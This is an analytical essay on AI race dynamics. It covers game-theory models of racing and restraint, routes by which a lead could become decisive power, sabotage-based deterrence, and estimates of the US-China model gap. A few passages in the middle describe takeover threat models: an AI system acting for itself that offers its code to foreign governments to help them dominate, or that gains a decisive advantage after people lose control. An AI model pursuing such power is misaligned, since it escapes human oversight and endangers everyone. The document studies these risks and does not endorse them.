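In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely a disaster is. In the model, the danger rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

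In one example, two teams have capabilities that are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each team chooses a level of precautions, also from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its system will be safe if it wins. Each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, both choose precautions of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A team that cut its precautions to 0.4 would win about 60 percent of the time, but its chance of winning safely would fall from 25 to 24 percent.

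If the teams know both capabilities, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead. If it took more, the follower could win by taking none. The average lead between two such random numbers is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. With a known lead of 0.1, the leader takes almost no precautions and the chance of disaster is 90 percent, compared with only 20 percent for a known lead of 0.8.

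Learning about the rival is only part of the problem, though. If each team knows only its own capability, the average chance of disaster in this example is also 67 percent, because strong teams realise they can probably win while weak teams gamble. Knowing the rival's capability as well makes close races more dangerous and unequal races safer. A leader far ahead could therefore make the world safer by letting its rival see the gap, as long as it used its lead to take more care.

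*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how uncertainty about the technology affects two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. In some cases, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to get ahead. When the states are less sure what it would take to succeed, pausing makes sense for a wider range of leads and possible losses. A leader that demonstrates a breakthrough could thus encourage its rivals to race by showing that the goal is within reach.

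### When observation supports restraint

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms with this preference would stop. In their model, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each advance in the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. They assume that stopping is permanent because rebuilding the teams and equipment needed to restart could be too costly.

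The race always ends if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. At some point, a firm would rather stop than go on alone, even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues. Both may then race forever. In the version of the model with constant rates, this can happen only if the average delay is longer than

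(λ − α + β) / (rα).

Here λ is the yearly hazard of disaster during the race, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. With α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and r at 0.1, the limit is 15 years if λ is 1 and seven years if λ is 0.6. Greater danger makes restraint easier because it makes racing forever worth less.

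These limits are generous because both firms know that the other is rational. Suppose instead that each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. With the first set of values and an average delay of three years, two rational firms could both stop at once, although they could also race forever. With a delay of one year, they always race forever. Because news arrives faster, a firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops, so neither will stop without proof that the other has. If the delay falls below about seven months, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow. Even with instant news, Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee only that two rational firms have at most about a 30 percent chance of racing forever.

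In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. The model assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI capabilities could. AI poses no danger as long as the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. The firms can therefore avoid danger by advancing only as fast as safety research does, and each can threaten to race if the other does.

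A firm might break this arrangement by racing in secret with an internal model. Its rival finds out only when the firm deploys the model, and by then the firm has a lead. Whether the threat still works depends on the delay before deployment and on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. The table applies their formula to made-up values: a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 35 percent and cuts its rival's by 22 percent, safety research moves at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

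| Yearly hazard when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 6 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 8.9 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

If the danger is small, each firm prefers to race whatever the other does, so observing the rival does not help. If the danger is very large, a firm keeps to the safe pace even without seeing its rival. Secrecy matters when the danger is between these extremes, because a long enough delay in observing the rival then makes cheating worthwhile. Both firms racing is still an equilibrium at every delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal progress.

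### Why the models disagree

*Racing to the Precipice* gives each team one decision, so a team cannot reward a rival for being careful or punish it for cutting corners. A team can use information about capabilities only to judge how much risk it needs to take to win. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can respond to what they see, and restraint by one can lead to restraint by the other. The effect of information also depends on what kind it is.

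| What the racers learn | Whether they can respond to each other | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| How capable each of them is | No | Higher on average, but lower if one is known to be far ahead |
| That the goal is within reach | No | Higher, because more of them race |
| That a rival has stopped for good | Yes, by stopping | Usually lower, but higher if faster news makes waiting too attractive |
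| That a rival is going faster than agreed | Yes, by speeding up | Lower, if the danger is neither very small nor very large |

An inspector could in principle confirm that a company has slowed down without revealing how far ahead it is or how its methods work. Rivals would then have a reason to hold back without learning details that would tempt them to gamble. In practice these kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who checks whether a company is training a stronger model will also learn a good deal about how strong its models are. The inspector would have to keep that secret, and rivals would have to trust the inspector's word.

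Restraint also depends on whether the follower can still respond when it discovers that the leader has cheated. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that races in secret earns higher profits afterwards, but its rival can still race and the danger still threatens both. If discovery took two years and safety research moved at half of full speed, the cheater would be ahead by a year of full-speed progress. If that were enough for a decisive advantage, racing in response would come too late, and the delays in the table above would be far too long. The follower would need to discover the cheating before the hidden lead became decisive, however small the profit from cheating.

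## Judging whether a lead is large enough to be decisive

A leader with far better technology still has to turn it into power over others. It could outgrow them economically, become able to defeat them militarily, or take over a state that is already powerful. How large a lead it needs depends on the route. A firm that gains control of a government needs no army of its own, while a state that wants to disarm a nuclear rival needs an attack that is almost certain to work.

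### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows at 30 percent a year while everyone else grows at 5 percent. Its output starts at a third of everyone else's combined, and this ratio rises at 25 percent a year, the difference between the two growth rates. With continuous compounding, the country's share of world output reaches s after

T = ln(3s / (1 − s)) / 0.25

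years. It passes half of world output in about 4.4 years and 90 percent in about 13. If the others copy enough of its technology to grow faster themselves, it takes much longer.

| Growth of everyone else | Years until the leader has half | Years until it has 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 | 13 |
| 15% | 7.3 | 22 |
| 25% | 22 | 66 |

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explains how AI could open such a gap. At present, a large economy does not grow faster just because it is large. Once AI systems and robots can do every kind of work, a country can spend its output on more of them, and they produce more output in turn, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. In an example from Forethought, one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year, which puts the larger one 14 years ahead. If both follow the same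 path until output doubles every two years, the larger one is still 14 years ahead, but those years now contain seven doublings, so it is 128 times as large as the other.

Davidson accepts that trade weakens this argument. If the other countries trade with one another, they form a single economy three times the size of the leader's, and the leader falls behind. So the leader needs more than half of world output for its size to be an advantage. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would go from 25 to about 73 percent.

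Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. AI is worth most in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. American AI systems might tell workers in Germany how to build new robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied, much as Bostrom had suggested, that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research. That may protect research methods, but customers could still take robots apart to learn how they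 work.

A single company would find this route harder. Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion, so to match that in time, the company's capital would have to double every month. He first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after human-level AI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, though he later thought faster doubling more plausible.

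Even a huge economic lead does not guarantee that other countries will obey. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States therefore has about 94 percent of the two countries' combined output, yet it cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia considers vital, because Russia has nuclear weapons.

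### Defeating nuclear retaliation

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that a state without advanced AI would be dangerous to invade if it could still destroy some of the attacker's cities. It could do this without missiles by smuggling bombs into those cities in advance.

Nikita Lalwani, who was interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, described three ways to defeat a rival's retaliation. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons before launch, cut communications between its leaders and its weapons, or shoot down whatever it launched.

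Submarines are the hardest to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely works under water, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but a navy could respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Missile launchers on trucks are easier to destroy, because AI is good at finding vehicles in satellite images. Their owners can still protect them with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced technology.

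The attacker has to find every target at once. Winter-Levy said a single submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attack destroys each target with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it destroys all N targets is p^N.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
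| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The attacker also can't easily estimate p without trying the attack. If a method works in n trials without failure, the attacker can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. Showing that an attack works 99.9 percent of the time would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the attacker cannot practise on the rival's submarines without starting a war. It could practise on its own, but that would not reveal a decoy or a backup radio link that only the rival has. Because some failures have a common cause, the table somewhat understates the attacker's chance of success, since an attack that finds one submarine will probably find others. Common causes also make trials less informative, because one hidden flaw could ruin every strike.

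How certain an attacker has to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest gain that would justify a first strike as

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. With D at 100 and I at 1, V is about 2 if success is 99 percent likely, 6 if it is 95 percent likely, and 102 if the odds are even. An attacker that valued world domination as highly as its own cities would therefore strike at little better than even odds. Most governments have more to lose than that. An AI system acting for itself might not care about cities at all.

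Aschenbrenner expects a leader in superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. Amadori and colleagues report his suggestion that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That many interceptors might stop a missile attack even if each one were unreliable, but they would not stop a smuggled bomb. Rivals would also see the factories and have time to respond. Winter-Levy worries more about changes that rivals cannot see. If AI suddenly made a state much better at analysing data it already collects, other states might not know that their forces had become vulnerable. Even then, the leader would need time to test the system, rewrite its war plans and convince a president to risk the country on it.

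### Taking over a state from inside

A firm that cannot defeat an army may be able to gain control of one, as the East India Company, a British trading company, did in Bengal. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, its roughly 3,000 soldiers faced about 50,000, but the company had made a secret deal with one of the opposing commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back. The company installed him as ruler and in 1765 obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for a much larger army. The company's weapons and training helped, but its lead over Bengal was far smaller than a direct conquest would have required.

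AI could make such a takeover easier by replacing people who might refuse to take part. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them or stand aside. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed. Davidson suggests that a small group could gain unprecedented control if obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy. A firm might also try to make officials too dependent on its models to regulate it.

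An AI system acting for itself would have further options. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. AI systems might also gain power without plotting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual transfer in which competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, even though each system does what its user intends.

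Taking over one state, however, is not the same as dominating the world. A firm that captured the United States would gain its nuclear arsenal, but China and Russia would still have theirs. The East India Company also remained subject to a stronger power, the British government, which took over its territories in 1858. Capture is therefore most dangerous when the state already has a large lead over others.

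### The American atomic monopoly

The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest historical case to a decisive technological lead, but the United States got surprisingly little from it.

The United States had very few atomic bombs: two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in 1949. A team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one, and in 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. President Truman did not receive a formal report on the number of bombs until April 1947.

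In the late 1940s, American atomic bombs could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union without winning a war. A plan from late 1948 called for dropping 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that this attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. The committee did not think it would make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance into western Europe. The United States had few troops to stop that advance because it had reduced its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million.

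Nobody knew how long the American monopoly on atomic bombs would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, warned that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might take as long as 20 years, partly because he believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore. In 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most likely by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. The CIA repeated its old estimate on September 20, although American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test.

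Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The main Soviet bottleneck was uranium, which came from captured German stocks and from mines in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Without the spies, the monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951, when the United States had 300 to 400 bombs. Fuchs had also reported how much uranium and plutonium the United States was producing, so Soviet leaders could estimate how weak the American arsenal was.

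Others besides Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In early 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the ability of any country that was not a firm ally to make atomic weapons. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union out of eastern Germany and threaten to destroy its cities if it refused. The American government followed neither proposal. Winter-Levy says its leaders did not expect the public to tolerate a first strike and did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. In April 1950 a major policy review, NSC 68, rejected preventive war as morally repugnant and unlikely to force a surrender.

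The bomb did not frighten Stalin into giving way either. In June 1948 he cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs.

The American advantage may have been greatest after its nuclear monopoly ended. In 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union about five. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the military balance kept moving in America's favour until the early 1950s. A leader can therefore be the first to have a technology years before it could win with it. AI might shorten this delay, since a developer can copy a model far faster than anyone could make plutonium. But each copy needs chips to run on, and the leader would still need factories to make drones and interceptors.

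### What rivals can do in time

Followers do not have to match the leader if they can pool their resources or slow it down. In Davidson's example, countries with three-quarters of world output could outgrow a leader with one quarter if they traded freely among themselves. The leader would try to break up such a coalition by offering some members access to its AI. The leader's own coalition could also split. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might not try to outgrow the others in the first place, although Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together.

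Leaders and followers can both use export controls. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they might outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on AI chips. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. In Sytsma's simulations, cutting off a leader's chips usually failed once the leader's technology was improving itself, so a follower would need to act before then.

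Sabotage delays a project, and whether the delay is enough depends on how often the saboteur can attack. If a successful attack sets the leader back four months and half of attacks succeed, each attempt delays the leader by two months on average. A follower would then have to attack every two months just to keep the leader from getting any closer to finishing. The leader would also learn from each attack what to repair.

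A follower that expects sabotage to fail might go to war, even if both sides would be better off with a peaceful deal. In 1995 Fearon explained this as a *commitment problem*. The leader can promise not to abuse its future power, but once it has that power, nothing makes it keep the promise.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 10 this year and 90 in all later years. The winner of a war would take all the remaining benefits, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The follower has an even chance of winning today, so war now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40, to it. Next year its chance will be only 10 percent, so war will be worth 0.1 × 90 − 10, or −1, and the leader will have no reason to offer it anything. The most the leader can give it before then is this year's 10, so the follower attacks now. If its chance fell only to 45 percent, waiting could give it as much as 40.5 (10 this year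 and 30.5 later), and the two could avoid war.

Robert Powell showed in 2006 that the same mechanism explains many kinds of war, and that a deal breaks down when power shifts too far and too fast for the rising side to compensate the other. A rapid improvement in AI could be such a shift. Very destructive weapons make a breakdown less likely, however. If each side in the example lost 40 by going to war, attacking now would be worth only 10 to the side falling behind, and the leader could offer it that much. Fearon's view of AI also fits his theory, because if AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, it does not shift power enough to justify a preventive war.

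Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may think superintelligence is science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over what happens in its data centres. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

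### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would expect them to disable its project first. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. If every state knew that its project was vulnerable, none would gain much by racing.

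Wildeford and Delaney compare the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step should provoke an attack. A nuclear strike on a city would almost certainly destroy it, whereas a developer whose data centre is sabotaged can rebuild it or train its model elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also not be credible. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project.

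Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on punishing an attack afterwards, so it would work even if nobody could tell who carried out the sabotage. They also think a vague threshold can deter, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. Their reply answers the point about attribution, but not the risk that the victim retaliates anyway.

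Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr make a more serious objection. They argue that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project, because the worst sabotage can do is take away what the state would lose by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the state would still have to spend heavily on protecting itself and might choose less provocative methods. Their response is about slowing a leader rather than deterring it. But if sabotage works, it can prevent a decisive advantage even if the threat deters no one.

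The threat of attack probably could not hold back a state's AI development for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips would eventually let a state train powerful AI without huge data centres, which are easy to attack. As developers improve their defences against hackers and spies, missiles may become the only threat left. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead favours making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals have less reason to try one. But resilience also makes it harder to stop a state that is seeking domination.

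### How secrecy can provoke an attack

All of these countermoves require rivals to know roughly how far ahead the leader is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this requirement is MAIM's weak point. If a leader hides its progress, it may get too far ahead for anyone to stop it. Rivals that cannot see its progress may also assume the worst.

Suppose a follower would attack if it thought there was more than a 20 percent chance that the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage. If it can see the leader's work, it attacks only when the danger is real. If it can't see the work and puts the chance at 10 percent, it never attacks, and the leader succeeds one time in ten. If it puts the chance at 25 percent, it always attacks, even though three times out of four the leader was not close. A small increase in the follower's estimate can therefore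 trigger an attack, and the leader may not know that estimate.

Soviet secrecy had a similar effect in the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles but let nobody count them, and some American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful. By then the United States had begun a missile programme that left the Soviet Union far behind.

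If leaders become secretive only near the end, rivals will soon learn to treat a sudden loss of access as a warning. Regular inspections are therefore useful even if the leader can end them. In his chapter for Perry World House, Miles Brundage suggests accounting for how a country uses its large stocks of chips, so that little "dark compute" remains unexplained. This would reveal a large secret training run, but not a better algorithm that needs fewer chips.

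### The dispute over a decisive lead in AI

Those who expect a decisive lead base their view mainly on how fast AI might improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja agree with Aschenbrenner that a lead of a few months could be decisive. They also think being able to invent and deploy new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any particular weapon.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that inventions would reach the battlefield so quickly. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and think AI is unlikely to bring rapid military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly to produce them at great speed. This is a good argument that a lead of a few months in software alone would not be decisive. It is weaker when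 the leader stays ahead for several years or relies on cyberattacks, which do not need factories.

They also argue that an intelligence explosion would make people more likely to lose control of AI, and that no state or company would then have a decisive advantage. This risk should lower a government's hopes of winning, but it does not make a decisive advantage less likely overall, because the AI system itself might gain one.

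The leader could also reach advanced AI first and then lose its advantage through accidents. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries and firms that cope better with AI failures could overtake a leader that moved faster. This is plausible if failures are harmful but recoverable. Rivals are unlikely to overtake the leader, however, if it can disarm them before accidents erode its lead.

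On balance, a leader in AI software could gain a great deal of wealth and influence within a few years, but nuclear weapons make it much harder to dominate other great powers. The exceptions are an undetected breakthrough in finding or disabling those weapons, and the capture of a state that already has a large lead.

### Signs that a lead is turning into power

- The leader's share of the world's factories, power plants and robots is rising, not only its share of AI revenue.
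- It refuses profitable sales of its best AI or machines because buyers might learn from them.
- It is building interceptors, undersea sensors or drones in numbers that make sense only against a nuclear-armed rival.
- Nuclear rivals send more submarines to sea, disperse their launchers or prepare to fire at the first warning, which suggests that they no longer trust their deterrent.
- A government or army cannot replace one firm's AI within a few months, and nobody outside the firm can check how it behaves.
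- Inspectors lose access while the leader's computing power keeps growing.
- Sabotage or a cut in chip supplies sets the leader back by weeks instead of months.
- Other great powers concede on matters for which they were previously willing to risk war.

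## A worked assessment of the leading AI developers and their followers

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight AI model was 93 days behind the best public closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) got this figure by counting the days since a public closed model first scored at least as high as the open-weight model. The leaders in this comparison are American companies, and most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so estimates of the open-closed gap and the US-China gap overlap a great deal.

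Several major open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind on the day their weights came out. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

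A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so the result depends on the date of measurement. A follower that releases a model every four months and is always 64 days behind at release is about 124 days behind on average, which is close to two other estimates. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI estimates four months. Epoch, unlike Mozilla, does not campaign for open models.

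Other estimates are longer. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Why the measurements disagree

The estimated gap between Chinese and US models can vary several-fold with the choice of benchmark. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) placed Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier in July on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. On Epoch's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Kimi K3 beat every other model at building web pages, but on FrontierMath,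 a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage of a score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. These percentages are a poor measure of the gap in time, because two models near the top of a test can differ by a few points and still be many months apart.

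The figures also describe past performance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. For Moonshot alone, the central forecast was December 23. Moonshot may have beaten that date. When it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model had already passed Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview. This comparison uses a different index, so it is only mild evidence that the forecast was too pessimistic about Moonshot.

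The leader's released models understate its capabilities. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, but the public could not use Fable 5 until June 9, 105 days later. Counted from February, Ergo's lag on December 3 would be 282 days instead of 177. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for as long before release, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about six and a half months behind, which is within Wang's range. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so six and a half months is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

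### What followers build and what they borrow

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities that Chinese developers have built at home from those they get from the United States. The home-grown part comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, spying, researchers who return from abroad, training environments bought from US suppliers, and the use of American models as research tools. The distinction matters because a leader can hope to cut off the derived part, and because that part would shrink by itself if the leader stopped moving.

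Chinese developers have strong researchers but far fewer chips than American ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the total American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

China makes up some of the difference with American chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which they can do because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. But closing these routes might matter less than Anthropic suggests. It cites a study in which stricter controls would leave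 the United States with about 11 times China's computing power. If the ratio is now nine, and research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, the American speed advantage would grow by only about 10 percent.

A developer can have plenty of computing power and still lag. Amazon makes its own AI chips and faces no export controls, yet its best open-weight model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's.

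### How much distillation contributes

In distillation, a weaker model learns from a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model can also grade the weaker model's work. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic says that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to hold at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by SCSP, an American think tank, breaks down the allegations by company. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts saw other explanations for the companies' progress, including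 greater efficiency.

Chinese sources disagree about how much the country's AI companies rely on distillation. DeepSeek said in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model contained AI-written text. China Daily credits the narrowing gap to advances by DeepSeek and a growing number of other Chinese developers. But Anthropic's paper cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the country's AI companies depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who said they use it as a shortcut.

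The best attempt to estimate the effect is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer match a broad set of capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Data is not a serious obstacle. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) were enough to distill R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax, one of the accused companies, may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The size of the distilled model is more of a limit. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, so the follower still has to build the systems to do it.

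The number of exchanges is a poor guide to which company benefited. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, yet Moonshot has the strongest open-weight model. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the US-China gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that these changes cannot separate the effect of Chinese engineering from that of copying. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* finds that Chinese scores rose faster than American ones from about autumn 2025, but lists several possible reasons besides distillation, including that catching up may simply be easier and that developers may have trained for the skills that popular benchmarks test.

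Leaders and followers borrow from each other. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. A leader gains less from borrowing than a follower does, because the models it can borrow are weaker than its own.

### What a three-month lag implies

A three-month lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. One common measure of capability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. At that rate, a leader three months ahead can do tasks 1.7 times as long as its follower can. If progress became twice as fast, the doubling time would fall to two months and the ratio would rise to 2.8. When the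 leader's model could do a ten-hour task, the follower's could do a six-hour task at the slower rate but only a three-and-a-half-hour task at the faster one.

Whether the lead grows depends on the catch-up half-life and on how fast the leader's research is compared with what the follower's would be if it learned nothing from the leader. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula gives about 1.8 if the two have the same research labour.

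In the equation for the gap, the lead settles at 1.44 × h × (1 − 1/s), where h is the half-life and s is the leader's relative speed. If the leader is 1.9 times as fast and the half-life is six months, that is 1.44 × 6 × 0.47, or 4.1 months.

| Catch-up half-life | Leader 1.2 times as fast | Leader 1.9 times as fast | Leader 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7 months | 2.1 months | 2.9 months |
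| 6 months | 1.4 months | 4.1 months | 5.8 months |
| 12 months | 2.9 months | 8.2 months | 11.5 months |
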